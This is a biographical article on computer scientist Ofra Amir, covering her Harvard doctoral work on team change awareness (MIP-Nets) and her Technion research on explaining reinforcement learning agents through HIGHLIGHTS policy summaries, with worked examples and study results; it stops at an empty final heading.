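# Ofra Amir's career, from doctoral work at Harvard to explainable reinforcement learning at the Technion

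## Career, students and collaborators

Ofra Amir is a computer scientist and associate professor in the Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Her research combines artificial intelligence with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design them to suit people. As a doctoral student at Harvard, she worked on software for human teams and studied which changes to a shared project each member needs to know about. At the Technion, she has mainly worked on explaining the behavior of AI agents, programs that repeatedly observe a situation and act. People who rely on an agent cannot watch everything it does, so Amir and her students look for the few most informative moments of its behavior.

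### Degrees, posts and honors

Amir earned her bachelor's and master's degrees in information systems engineering at Ben-Gurion University. She completed the master's summa cum laude in 2011, according to her Technion biography. The earliest paper listed in the bibliography *Ofra Amir* is from the same year and covers plan recognition in virtual laboratories. In plan recognition, a program infers a person's goal from their actions.

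Amir received her PhD in computer science from Harvard in 2016, advised by Barbara Grosz, then Higgins Professor of Natural Sciences. According to Harvard SEAS's *Five computer science graduate students named 2017 Siebel Scholars* (2016), she also interned at Microsoft Research and at the Berkman Center for Internet and Society, and co-chaired a 2015 symposium on intelligent systems for distributed human teamwork. Also in 2015, she received an honorable mention for best paper at the main conference on human-computer interaction, presumably for *From Care Plans to Care Coordination*, her only full paper in its proceedings. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, the program entry for a 2020 talk, Amir also lists positions as a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer at Harvard after her doctorate. She joined the Technion in 2017.

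When Amir joined the faculty, it was called the Faculty of Industrial Engineering and Management, and her papers and biographies from before 2023 use that name. It became the Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences on January 1, 2023. In Technion's *The Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences* (2023), Rann Smorodinsky, the dean at the time, explained that the faculty's research had shifted over two decades and that the old name no longer fitted most of its staff and students. Psychology, statistics and economics had been part of the faculty since its early years after 1958, and game theory, AI and cognition came later. This mix of fields suits Amir's work because her algorithms need testing on human participants.

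She was most likely promoted to associate professor in 2023 or early 2024. The American Technion Society's *Women Scientists Lead with ERC Grants* (December 7, 2022), which announced her Starting Grant from the European Research Council, listed her as an assistant professor. Her Technion research profile, *Ofra Amir*, listed her as an associate professor by May 2024. The profile also lists her former post as assistant professor of "Data and Decision Sciences", a name that did not exist before January 2023. This suggests that she was promoted after the renaming, unless the database applied the new name to old posts.

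The first of her larger honors was the Siebel Scholarship, which paid $35,000 for the final year of graduate study. The deans of 17 partner institutions chose 92 students worldwide that year. Harvard announced the award in October 2016 for the class of 2017, so accounts of her career give either year.

In 2019, Amir also received a J.P. Morgan Faculty Research Award, and the business magazine TheMarker included her in its list of 40 Israelis under 40. Columbia University's *CS Professors Part of the Inaugural J.P. Morgan Faculty Research Awards* describes the award program, then in its first year, as paying for a year of a graduate student's study.

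In June 2022 Amir joined the Global Young Academy, an international body of early-career researchers, for a five-year term. She was one of 39 new members from 24 countries. At least three members of the academy's selection committee assessed each application, in two rounds, first of all for scientific excellence and then for engagement with society.

### The lab and its students

Amir leads the AI and People group (APPL). As of December 2024, the Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* list named her as adviser on eight theses.

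| Student | Degree and year | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Daphna Lifschitz | MSc, 2019 | General Purpose Policy Summaries for Reinforcement Learning Agents |
| Ortal Ashkenazi | MSc, 2020 | Creating Screening Questionnaires from Archival Social Media Data |
| Svetlana Bikulov | MSc, 2021 | Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Query Cost |
| Ido Leshem | MSc, 2022 | On whether explainable AI helps people notice an AI system's blind spots |
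| Yael Septon | MSc, 2023 | Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents |
| Rani Khoury | MSc, 2023 | Analysis of Digital Internal Organizational Communication and its Relationship with Organizational Growth |
| Zohar Gilad | PhD, 2023 | Examining the Interplay between Human-AI Interactions and User Perceptions |
| Rafael Shalala | PhD, 2023 | Asynchronous Invention Activities in Data Science at Scale |

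Only three of the eight are about reinforcement learning, the method of training agents by trial and error that dominates Amir's best-known papers. Shalala's doctorate is part of a line of work on education. In an "invention activity", data science students devise and test their own quantitative measures and get automatic feedback on them. According to the Technion, the project is meant to help them understand the concepts better. A second education project gives students working together on an assignment information about their group's progress.

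Two more doctoral students have done much of the recent work on explanation. Yotam Amitai has a first degree in mechanical engineering and a master's on human-robot interaction. His thesis, summarized in Technion's *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations*, develops displays that let a user compare two agents where their choices differ, see what would have happened after a different action, or call up particular situations. He presented it at a faculty seminar on Tuesday, October 8, which matches the 2024 calendar. The Technion's list did not yet include the thesis that December, so he was probably near the end of the degree. *Ofra Amir*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, shows that he was still publishing with her in 2025, with co-authors including Guy Avni and Reuth Mirsky.

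As a doctoral student, Sahar Admoni presented her research plan at an autonomous agents conference in Cyprus in May 2026. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes two projects, both with papers she co-wrote with Amir. One uses a large language model to turn records of an agent's behavior into a written account of how it tends to act. The other measures whether the reasons a language model gives for an answer match the features of the question that actually drove the answer. Admoni also plans to let a language model rank or refine the actions a trained agent proposes, which might improve the agent without further training.

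The group includes members from outside computer science. Amir co-supervises Elad Yacobson, a postdoctoral fellow in another Technion research group. In her ELLIS advertisement for another postdoctoral post, *Postdoctoral Researcher in User-Centered Explainable AI*, she invited both cognitive scientists and AI researchers to apply and listed behavioral scientists and statisticians among the group's collaborators.

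Amir's publications outside reinforcement learning include a dataset of election fraud claims on Twitter (2021), a study of how images spread in the misinformation campaign around the 2020 US election (2022), and work on the clinical usefulness of prediction models in intensive care (2022). Others concern people's attitudes to AI systems, the field of Gilad's doctorate. *The Effects of Warmth and Competence Perceptions on Users' Choice of an AI System* (2021) applies two concepts from social psychology to that choice, warmth (how well-meaning someone seems) and competence (how able they seem). *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening: When Help Backfires* (2025) finds that an assistant that offers help unasked can put people off. Both papers bear on whether people will want to use a system, which accuracy figures don't measure.

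### Main collaborators

Grosz, Amir's doctoral adviser, is known for research on dialogue between people and computers and on how several agents plan together. Krzysztof Gajos, also a professor of computer science at Harvard, works on interactive systems. One of his doctoral students in Amir's time built tools to help people come up with creative ideas. Amir wrote *From Care Plans to Care Coordination* with Grosz and Gajos, about the teams that look after children with complex medical conditions. Amir also wrote *Personalized change awareness* (2019) with them, which grew out of her dissertation on what teammates need to know.

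Finale Doshi-Velez, a machine learning researcher at Harvard, has worked on reinforcement learning for clinical decisions, according to the podcast TalkRL. A doctor would have good reason to ask how an agent behaves before following its advice. She, Amir and David Sarne, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, wrote the 2018 paper *Agent Strategy Summarization*, which set out a research agenda for describing an agent's behavior to people. In the same year, Ofra Amir and Dan Amir published HIGHLIGHTS, a method for choosing which moments of an agent's behavior to show. Elisabeth André, who works on human-centered AI at the University of Augsburg in Germany, co-wrote a 2021 article that combined such selections with explanations of single decisions.

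### Agents, policies and explanations

A self-driving car illustrates the terms that these papers share. The car's software is the *agent*. The *state* is the description of the situation that the car's sensors supply at each moment, such as the car's position and speed, the other vehicles, and a person at the curb. The agent picks an *action*, such as braking or keeping the same speed, and the action leads to a new state, where the agent chooses again.

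Designers guide the agent with a *reward*, a number it receives after each action. They might subtract 1 for every second of travel and 1,000 for hitting someone. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Without being told when to brake, the agent tries both actions in many situations and gradually favors the one that leads to more reward. Training produces a *policy* (some of the papers call it a strategy), the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

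Many agents make the choice by way of *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. In symbols, for a policy π, a state s and an action a:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1, in which case all rewards count equally.

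Suppose the car nears a crossing where a pedestrian may step out. If it brakes, the rest of the trip takes 65 seconds and nobody is hurt, so with γ = 1 the Q-value of braking is −65. If it keeps its speed, the rest of the trip takes 60 seconds, but there is a 2 percent chance that it hits the pedestrian at once, which ends the trip. The Q-value of keeping speed is then 0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.98 × (−60) = −78.8. Braking has the higher value, so the agent brakes. At an empty crossing, the Q-values are −65 for braking and −60 for keeping speed, so the agent keeps its speed.

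The example has two actions and round numbers. In a real agent, a neural network may estimate the Q-values for an enormous number of states, and no one can work out the resulting policy from the network's parameters. People therefore need explanations, which come in two broad kinds.

A *local explanation* deals with one decision, such as why a car braked at a particular moment. One common form is the saliency map, an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the decision. If the marks fall on a pedestrian, the braking makes sense, but if they fall on a billboard behind the pedestrian, the car may have done the right thing for a bad reason. A *global explanation* deals with the agent's behavior across situations, such as how much room the car leaves cyclists or whether it slows down in rain. One approach is to train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the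 policy. Another is a *policy summary*, a short selection or description of the agent's behavior meant to convey the whole policy.

Which kind of explanation a person needs depends on what they have to decide. An accident investigator wants to know about one decision. Amir is concerned with people who must choose between agents, decide how much autonomy to allow one, or work alongside it. For them, explanations of individual past decisions are a poor guide to what the agent will do in the next unfamiliar situation. They could in principle piece the agent's policy together from hundreds of these local explanations, but few would have the time, and a passenger in a moving car has none. Amitai made a related complaint in *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations*, a 2023 paper on his doctoral research. He wrote that current methods favored local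 decisions over global behavior, although people who misunderstand an agent may misuse it or even come to harm.

Global explanations also have a drawback, because they leave almost everything out. A viewer who sees the car handle five crossings well has to guess about the sixth. Admoni objects that methods built on demonstrations leave too much for the user to interpret, so she prefers written summaries. But she acknowledges that readers can be persuaded by a fluent text that doesn't match what the agent does.

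## Doctoral research on what teammates need to know

### The care-team problem

A child with a complex health condition may see several kinds of medical professional, and parents and community organizations also take part in the care. These people mostly act on their own, but their decisions sometimes affect one another. For example, a treatment for one condition can rule out a treatment for another. A clinician who doesn't hear about a change may prescribe something that conflicts with it, but clinicians who receive every update have too much to read and may miss the one that matters.

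Amir and Grosz were working on this problem by 2013. One of their papers that year proposed software agents to help patients and care providers write, monitor and revise a shared care plan. It won second prize in a conference track for challenges and visions, according to Grosz (2024). Another paper, *Information Sharing for Care Coordination* (Amir, Grosz and colleagues, 2013), described early work on agents that decide which information to share with a care team.

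*From Care Plans to Care Coordination* (2015) studied teams at a university medical center. Shared care plans were known to improve coordination, but teams rarely used them, according to the abstract on Harvard DASH's *Amir, Ofra* page. The study identified five features that make the teams' work hard to coordinate: a flat team structure, loosely coupled activities, long duration, constant revision of plans, and members working on time scales that are out of sync.

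Earlier methods for deciding what to share didn't fit such teams because the methods required a complete model of the task, including the possible actions and states and the team's goals. Even a method that Amir, Grosz and Roni Stern published in 2014 required one. Care teams might agree on broad treatment goals, but they never write out a full long-term plan that software could use.

### Mutual Influence Potential Networks

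In *Mutual Influence Potential Networks* (2016), Amir, Grosz and Gajos used a record of what people do instead of the plan. A neurologist may change a patient's treatment many times but will probably keep dealing with the same kinds of problem and affecting the same colleagues. Software that tracks a team's work for long enough can therefore learn who is responsible for what.

The record consists of sessions, each listing who acted, when, and which objects they added, modified or deleted. In a jointly written document, the objects are paragraphs. When someone starts a new session, the software has to choose a fixed number of objects to tell them about. This number, called the communication budget, limits how much the person has to read.

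A Mutual Influence Potential Network, or MIP-Net, has a node for each person and a node for each object. The edges between the nodes have weights:

- The weight between a person and an object counts how often that person has acted on it, and so reflects the person's responsibilities.
- The weight between two objects counts how often someone has changed both in one session, which suggests that the objects depend on each other.

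After each session, the software adds 1 to the weight between the person and each object they changed, and between each pair of those objects. Deleted objects stay in the network because their connections may still reveal a link between other objects. People are not linked directly, only through objects they have both worked on.

An algorithm called MIP-DOI then scores each object. DOI stands for "degree of interest", a concept that George Furnas introduced in 1986 for deciding which parts of a large structure to show a user. For an object o, a person p and the object f that the person is starting to work on, the score is:

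DOI(o | p, f) = α · API(o) + β₁ · D(o, p) + β₂ · D(o, f)

API(o) is the object's general importance to the team, measured as the total weight of its edges. D(o, p) is the object's proximity to the person, and D(o, f) is its proximity to the object they are starting on. The coefficients α, β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts. The algorithm shares the highest-scoring objects, up to the budget.

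The proximity of two nodes depends on their shared neighbors, the nodes that have an edge to both. In the full formula, given in *Personalized Change Awareness* (Amir, Grosz and colleagues, 2019), each shared neighbor u adds 1/log w(u), where w(u) is the total weight of u's edges. A neighbor with few other connections therefore counts for more than one with many. *MIP-Nets* (Amir, Grosz and Gajos, 2016), which describes the method more briefly, also includes the weight of any direct edge between the two nodes.

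This example, with invented names and numbers, uses the shared-neighbor formula. Noa, Eli and Tom are writing a grant proposal. Noa has edited the results and the summary together in two sessions. Since then, Eli has edited the budget and the timeline together in three sessions, and Tom has edited the budget and the summary together in one. The weight between Noa and each of her paragraphs is therefore 2, as is the weight between those two paragraphs. The corresponding weights are 3 for Eli's sessions and 1 for Tom's.

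Noa now returns and starts on the results. Three paragraphs have changed since her last session, and the budget allows the software to show her one. With α = 0.1, β₁ = β₂ = 1 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Changed paragraph | General importance | Proximity to Noa | Proximity to the results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 6 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.04 |
| Budget | 8 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.92 |
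| Timeline | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The summary and Noa share one neighbor, the results paragraph, whose edges have a total weight of 4, so the summary's proximity to Noa is 1/log 4 = 0.72. The software shows Noa the change to the summary. If it had considered only general importance, it would have shown her the budget, which has had the most edits. The budget still scores well because Tom edited it together with the summary, so a change to the budget could affect Noa's work even though she has never edited it.

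### Tests on Wikipedia and in simulation

Amir and colleagues first tested the method on the revision histories of 24 high-quality Wikipedia articles. The method had to predict which paragraphs the next editor would change. They assumed that editors want to know about changes to paragraphs they are about to edit. The data did not show the order of edits within a revision, so they had to leave out the focus term.

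When the algorithm ranked paragraphs by general importance alone, the next editor changed 88 percent of its top five. The figure was 81 percent when it ranked them by proximity to the editor alone and 84 percent when it weighted the two equally. Choosing paragraphs at random gave 70 percent, and ranking by the most recent or most frequent edits did little better. The network therefore contained useful information, but personalization made the predictions worse on average. Knowing who the editor was helped in only eight of the articles, typically longer ones. Wikipedia is a poor test of a method that learns people's roles, because it has no clear division of roles and most editors make only one revision.

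The other test simulated five partners who took turns coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same color. Each connection represented a dependency, such as the one between a paper's results and its introduction. Each partner worked mainly on one cluster of points and could recolor three per turn. Partners knew which points were connected but not their current colors. The algorithm had a record of the changes but no information about the connections. A shared point counted as relevant if it was connected to one that the partner was about to recolor.

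When the algorithm used proximity to the partner's starting point, 40 percent of the points it shared in the first 15 rounds were relevant, and 69 percent after that. When it used proximity to the partner, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. In the 2019 article, about 27 percent were relevant with random choice under the same settings, and about 90 percent with an algorithm that can see the connections. Adding general importance to the starting-point version helped early on, when the network held little information, but hurt later.

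The simulation suits the method because the simulated partners tend to recolor nearby points together, and MIP-Nets learn from this kind of pattern. Real teams may behave less regularly. The method also has little data to learn from at the start of a project, and it would work badly in a team whose roles change often.

### The change-awareness study

For the 2019 article, Amir and colleagues built the method into a tool for Google Docs and tested it on people. When an author returned to a document, the tool highlighted the changes that seemed most relevant to them. It could not predict which paragraph the author would start on, so it used the author's proximity to the whole section. It weighted large edits more than small ones and ignored trivial ones such as typo fixes. It let the weights of unused connections decay so that it could adapt when people's roles changed.

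The participants were 18 undergraduates in six teams of three. Over 7 to 10 days, each team updated summaries of three news stories: Brexit, the attempted coup in Turkey and the 2016 US primaries. Two members covered particular aspects of a story, such as politics and economics, and had 12 minutes per session to add ten news items. The third, a general editor, added whatever they had missed and kept the text coherent and within 3,000 words. Teammates could not talk to each other, so they relied mainly on the highlights to keep track of each other's work.

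Each team used a different kind of highlighting for each story. *All* highlighted every change since the author's last session, typically 10 to 15. *Personalized* highlighted up to five changes that MIP-DOI chose, and *Random* highlighted up to five chosen at random. The random version made it possible to separate the benefit of seeing fewer changes from the benefit of seeing the right ones.

| Average result | Personalized | Random | All |
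|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (5–35, lower is better) | 18.2 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| News items added, out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Agreement that seeing changes did not help (1–7, lower is better) | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Quality of the added text (1–3, higher is better) | 2.80 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| Items marked down for their placement | 19% | 29% | 22% |

Participants found the work easier and added more items when they saw fewer changes, however the tool had picked them. They were less likely to call the personalized highlights unhelpful, and their texts were of slightly higher quality than with random highlights; both differences were statistically significant. There was no significant difference in whether the highlights helped people place and align their edits, or in how participants ranked the three versions at the end.

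Quality improved because people with personalized highlights more often put a news item in the right section and near related text. The detailed ratings do not support the explanation in the article's introduction, which attributes the gain to fewer conflicts and redundancies. With personalized highlights, judges marked down 33 percent of items for conflicts, compared with 30 percent with random highlights. They marked down 7 percent for redundancy in both cases. Preventing conflicts was a main reason for the research, so this is a significant gap in the evidence.

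The personalized version did not differ significantly in quality from the one that showed everything. This is encouraging for a tool that hides most changes, but the ratings came from only 18 summaries, and a study of six teams could easily miss a modest loss in quality. None of the three tests involved clinicians, for whom a hidden change could be much more serious than a misplaced paragraph. In 2016, Amir and colleagues were also adding the algorithm to a system for monitoring care plans.

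### When to advise a learning agent

Amir and Grosz wrote their other 2016 paper on the use of limited attention, *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, with Ece Kamar and Andrey Kolobov of Microsoft Research. In the setting it studies, a "student" agent learns by reinforcement learning while a more experienced "teacher" can tell it which action to take. Existing rules for choosing when to give advice sped up learning, but they assumed that the teacher watched the student constantly, which is tiring for a human teacher, whose mind may also wander.

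The paper proposed that the student and teacher decide together when the student should get advice. For example, the student can signal when it may need help, so the teacher can do other things in between. According to the abstract on Harvard DASH, the joint strategies required less of the teacher's attention in experiments than strategies that left the choice to the teacher, and the student learned about as much. The experiments also examined how the results depended on what the teacher was told and how good the student was initially.

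This line of research uses a measure called state importance, which is how much is at stake in a choice. A teacher uses it to decide when to give advice. The 2018 HIGHLIGHTS method uses the same measure to select what is worth watching.

### Sharing beliefs about a teammate's goal

Amir later returned to teamwork, this time between a person and an agent. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested whether it helps people to see what an agent believes about their goal. In an online game, the participant plays a worker who walks to one of several numbered stations. The agent, called the fetcher, has to work out which station and bring the right tool there. The pair scores better if they need fewer steps.

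The fetcher starts with a probability for each station. When the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If four stations are equally likely and the worker moves away from two, the probabilities of those two fall from 25 percent to about 2 percent each, and the other two rise to about 48 percent each. The fetcher commits to a station once its probability exceeds 95 percent. Until then, it makes any move that brings it closer to all the leading candidates, or waits if no such move exists.

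The analysis covered 279 participants in three groups. One group always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see this by clicking a button, and the third never saw it. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps they took (p = 0.965), completion time (p = 0.928), satisfaction (p = 0.11) or perceived workload (p = 0.235).

The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception". The evidence comes from participants' written comments. ChatGPT analyzed them, and Amitai checked the analysis. Of the participants who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36 percent described its behavior as confusing, and 49 percent of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. These comments suggest that some people understood the fetcher better and changed their strategy, but they are weak evidence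 that people thought better of the collaboration, especially as satisfaction scores did not differ significantly.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have briefly overloaded people at critical moments, which might not show up in an overall workload score. It may also have contained little they didn't already know. Across the three groups, about 65 percent of participants noted that the fetcher's movements followed the worker's direction, so many could probably guess its beliefs by watching it move.

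## HIGHLIGHTS and the idea of summarizing a policy

### The case for policy summaries

Soon after joining the Technion, Amir began studying how people can get to know an agent's behavior before they rely on it. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne set out the problem in a short paper in 2018 and expanded it in *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019).

People who choose an agent, work with it or decide how much autonomy to give it need to know in advance how it will behave. The three therefore proposed a global explanation, a summary of the agent's behavior. For a medical agent, this would describe patients in a range of conditions and the treatment the agent would choose for each.

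Knowing how an agent works is not enough to predict its behavior. Amir and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Donald Norman, who found that people's mental models of systems are incomplete and unstable, and that people are bad at using them to predict what a system will do. Experience with the task isn't enough either. Someone who has driven for decades may never have seen a nearby car's tire explode, but a self-driving car may have to respond when one does.

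Some earlier tools let users question a robot about its behavior, but users have to know what to ask. A driver who has never thought about exploding tires won't ask about them. A summary shows users a selection of situations, so they don't have to think of them themselves.

Amir and colleagues also expected summaries to help legislators understand autonomous vehicles, which might shorten the approval process. Searches in English and Hebrew found no other public statement by Amir on AI risk, alignment or regulation, though a 2020 conference biography, *Ofra Amir*, lists the ethics of AI systems among her interests.

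### The parts of a summary

Both papers divide the problem into three parts, which the 2019 version illustrates with robots that search for victims after an earthquake. The first part is choosing which situations to show. The second is describing them in terms people understand. A robot works with raw sensor readings, but its operator may find a map showing the likelihood of a collapse in each area more useful. The third is an interface that lets the operator ask for more, such as the riskiest situations or those in which two robots would act differently.

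A program can choose situations for the summary by looking for states where the choice of action matters most, common states, a varied set of states, or states where two agents disagree. These criteria can conflict. For example, a rescue robot's highest-stakes moments may all be narrow escapes from collapsing buildings, so a summary of only those moments would not show how it handles a fire.

The 2019 paper added another approach, which picks the examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the policy. The learner might use imitation learning, which copies the action the agent takes in each state, or inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the agent's rewards from its behavior and works out a policy from them. No one knows which of the two is closer to how people generalize, and examples that suit one can work badly for the other.

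The program can also draw on human judgment. Researchers can ask people to program their own agents for the same task and see which situations the code people write treats differently, since those are probably the ones they consider important.

Amir and colleagues list many possible tests of a summary, including whether it helps people predict an agent's actions, identify its goals, work with it, or tell which of several agents will perform best. The first experiments on HIGHLIGHTS used this last test.

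### How HIGHLIGHTS works

In *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), Dan Amir and Ofra Amir compared their method to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players. Unlike scouting videos, which tend to leave out failures, a summary of an agent should include them.

HIGHLIGHTS looks for the moments when most is at stake. It scores each state by its importance, as in the earlier work on teaching agents:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

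The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in state s, so the score is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. In the earlier self-driving car example, the Q-values near the pedestrian were −65 for braking and −78.8 for keeping speed, which gives an importance of 13.8. At the empty crossing they were −65 and −60, which gives 5. A summary with room for one clip would therefore show the crossing with the pedestrian.

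The algorithm builds the summary while the agent acts in a simulator:

1. At each step, the agent takes the action its policy prescribes, and the program calculates the importance of the state.
2. If the summary has fewer than k clips, the program adds the state. If the summary is full, the program adds the state only if it is more important than the least important one already there, which it replaces.
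3. After a few more steps, the program saves a clip that shows what happened just before and after the chosen state.
4. The program considers no other state until a minimum gap has passed.
5. The process continues until the last simulation ends.

The program stores the clips in a priority queue, a data structure that lets it find the least important one quickly. It scores the importance of states as they occur, so it doesn't have to keep a record of every game.

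In the experiments, k was 5 and each clip had 40 states: 29 before the important state, the important state, and 10 after it. The surrounding states give context, since a viewer would learn little from a single second of driving. The gap was 50 states, and the program ran 50 simulations.

The gap stops clips from overlapping, but it can also make the program miss important states. If a fairly important state enters the summary and a far more important one follows 20 steps later, the program skips the second state, and the clip ends too early to show it.

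### A Pac-Man example

Amir and Amir tested the method on a version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating pellets while being chased by ghosts. A large "power pellet" briefly makes the ghosts edible. Pellets are worth 10 points, power pellets 50 and ghosts 200.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent is at a junction with a ghost close by on the left. Its Q-values are 900 for going right, 860 for up, 700 for down and 220 for left. The state's importance is 900 − 220 = 680. In an empty corridor, the Q-values might be 810 and 795, so the importance would be only 15.

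Suppose also that the summary has room for three clips and already contains these:

| Clip | Importance |
|---|---|
| Escape from a ghost in a corner | 700 |
| Escape from a ghost at another junction | 640 |
| Eating a power pellet and then a ghost | 420 |

The new state scores more than 420, so HIGHLIGHTS drops the power-pellet clip. The viewer now sees three escapes and doesn't learn that the agent can hunt ghosts.

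Amir and Amir designed a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to reduce this kind of repetition. It finds the clip whose important state is most similar to the new one and compares the new state's score with that clip's score alone. Here that clip is the escape at the other junction. The new escape scores 680 and the old one 640, so the new one replaces it and the power-pellet clip stays. If the new state had been most similar to the escape in the corner, which scores 700, the program would have discarded the new state.

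To judge how similar two states are, the program needs a measure of the distance between them. If each state is described by a list of numbers, the program can use the ordinary geometric distance between the two lists. The designers still have to make sure that states close by this measure also look similar to people.

### Two experiments on choosing an agent

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Every participant judged all three pairs of agents with each kind of summary.

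The clips did not show the score, so participants had to judge the agents by how they played. In practice, anyone who had the average scores could pick the better agent without watching a clip. The task is therefore an indirect test of understanding, but it has a clear right answer.

The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler summaries. One showed the first five clips of the agent's play, similar to what a viewer with limited time would see by watching from the start. The other showed five clips chosen at random. The second experiment, with 48 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, basic HIGHLIGHTS and random clips.

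Amir and Amir reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones. An odds ratio divides the odds with one kind of summary by the odds with another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If people chose correctly half the time with the weaker summary, a ratio of 2.38 would mean they chose correctly 70 percent of the time with the better one, and a ratio of 12.09 would mean 92 percent. Amir and Amir treat ratios from 1.5 to 3 as small effects, from 3 to 5 as medium and above 5 as large.

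| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio | Pairs of agents with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS over first moments | 40 | 12.09 | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 40 | 2.38 | 400 and 2,000 games |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 48 | 3.06 | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips | 48 | 5.15 | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS | 48 | 4.2 (this pair only) | 200 and 400 games |

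Random clips are the more demanding comparison because they come from the whole of the agent's play. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over them for only one pair of agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the 200- and 400-game agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the 200- and 2,000-game agents were so different that random clips were enough. In the second experiment, and in an analysis that pooled the data from both experiments, HIGHLIGHTS had an advantage for every pair.

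HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest pair, the 200- and 400-game agents. Participants often mentioned seeing a ghost catch the weaker agent or the stronger agent eat ghosts. Basic HIGHLIGHTS did worse on this pair than it had in the first experiment, which could have made HIGHLIGHTS-DIV look better than it was. But the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir included the earlier results for basic HIGHLIGHTS. They found no significant difference between the versions for the other two pairs.

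Clips of the agents' first moments misled participants most when they compared the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir suspect that the better agent took more risks early in the game. One participant expected it to die before the weaker agent because of its "risky turns." The opening clips also didn't show that it could eat power pellets and then hunt the ghosts. Someone who watches an agent for only a few minutes could make the same mistake.

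Participants also compared two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful. On average, they preferred HIGHLIGHTS to both simpler summaries, but the preference was significant only for the 2,000-game agent. The weaker agents may have had too few skills for the choice of clips to make much difference. Participants showed no significant preference between HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and the basic version.

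### Confidence and accuracy

After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. These ratings did not reliably reflect whether they had chosen well. In the first experiment, participants chose between the 400- and 2,000-game agents significantly more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS on one of the other pairs and with random clips on another. The article labels both pairs "low-difficulty", apparently by mistake, so it is unclear which result belongs to which pair.

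In the second experiment, people were again more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but not more confident. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, they were more confident than with the basic version on both the hardest and the easiest pairs. They were also more accurate on the hardest pair, but their accuracy on the easiest did not differ significantly.

Amir and Amir suggest that people can't tell what a short summary has left out, so they may think they have seen enough. This matters for decisions about autonomy, because someone who feels sure about an agent after five clips may stop supervising it. Amir and Amir planned to let people adjust the summaries and explore the agent's behavior in other states.

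### Problems with the importance score

Amir and Amir acknowledged that a single terrible action can inflate a state's importance, even if no agent would choose that action. This is most likely when there are many possible actions. On a two-lane road, for example, a car can almost always swerve into oncoming traffic, so even an uneventful stretch may look important.

Two states with invented Q-values illustrate the problem:

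| State | Q-values of the four actions | Importance | Gap between the best two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500, 495, 490, −500 | 1,000 | 5 |
| B | 500, 200, 180, 150 | 350 | 300 |

HIGHLIGHTS ranks state A first, although any sensible agent would avoid the fourth action and the other three are almost equally good. State B reveals more about the agent's skill, because the best action is worth at least 300 points more than any other.

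Amir and Amir proposed using the variance of the Q-values as an alternative. In this example it would not help, because it would still rank state A first, with a variance of about 186,000 against 20,000 for state B. Ranking by the gap between the Q-values of the best two actions would put state B first. The problem was probably less serious in the experiments because Pac-Man never has more than four moves to choose from.

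A second weakness is that the score depends on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. Suppose moving away from a ghost is really worth 600 points and moving toward it 50, so the state's importance should be 550. A poorly trained agent might estimate these values at 380 and 400. It would walk into the ghost, and HIGHLIGHTS would give the state an importance of only 20. The summary would probably leave out the mistake that a viewer most needs to see.

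This may be another reason participants had no significant preference for HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the two weaker agents. It also complicates comparisons, because two agents may rate different states as important, so their summaries may show different situations. Amir and Amir suggested combining the importance scores of several agents. They also suggested showing situations where the agents would act differently.

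Finally, a clip doesn't show how often the situation occurs. Participants sometimes based their choice on one event, such as a ghost catching the agent. If that happens in one game out of a hundred, a viewer may give it far too much weight. Amir and Amir wanted later summaries to show how likely each situation is.

### Use and extension by other researchers

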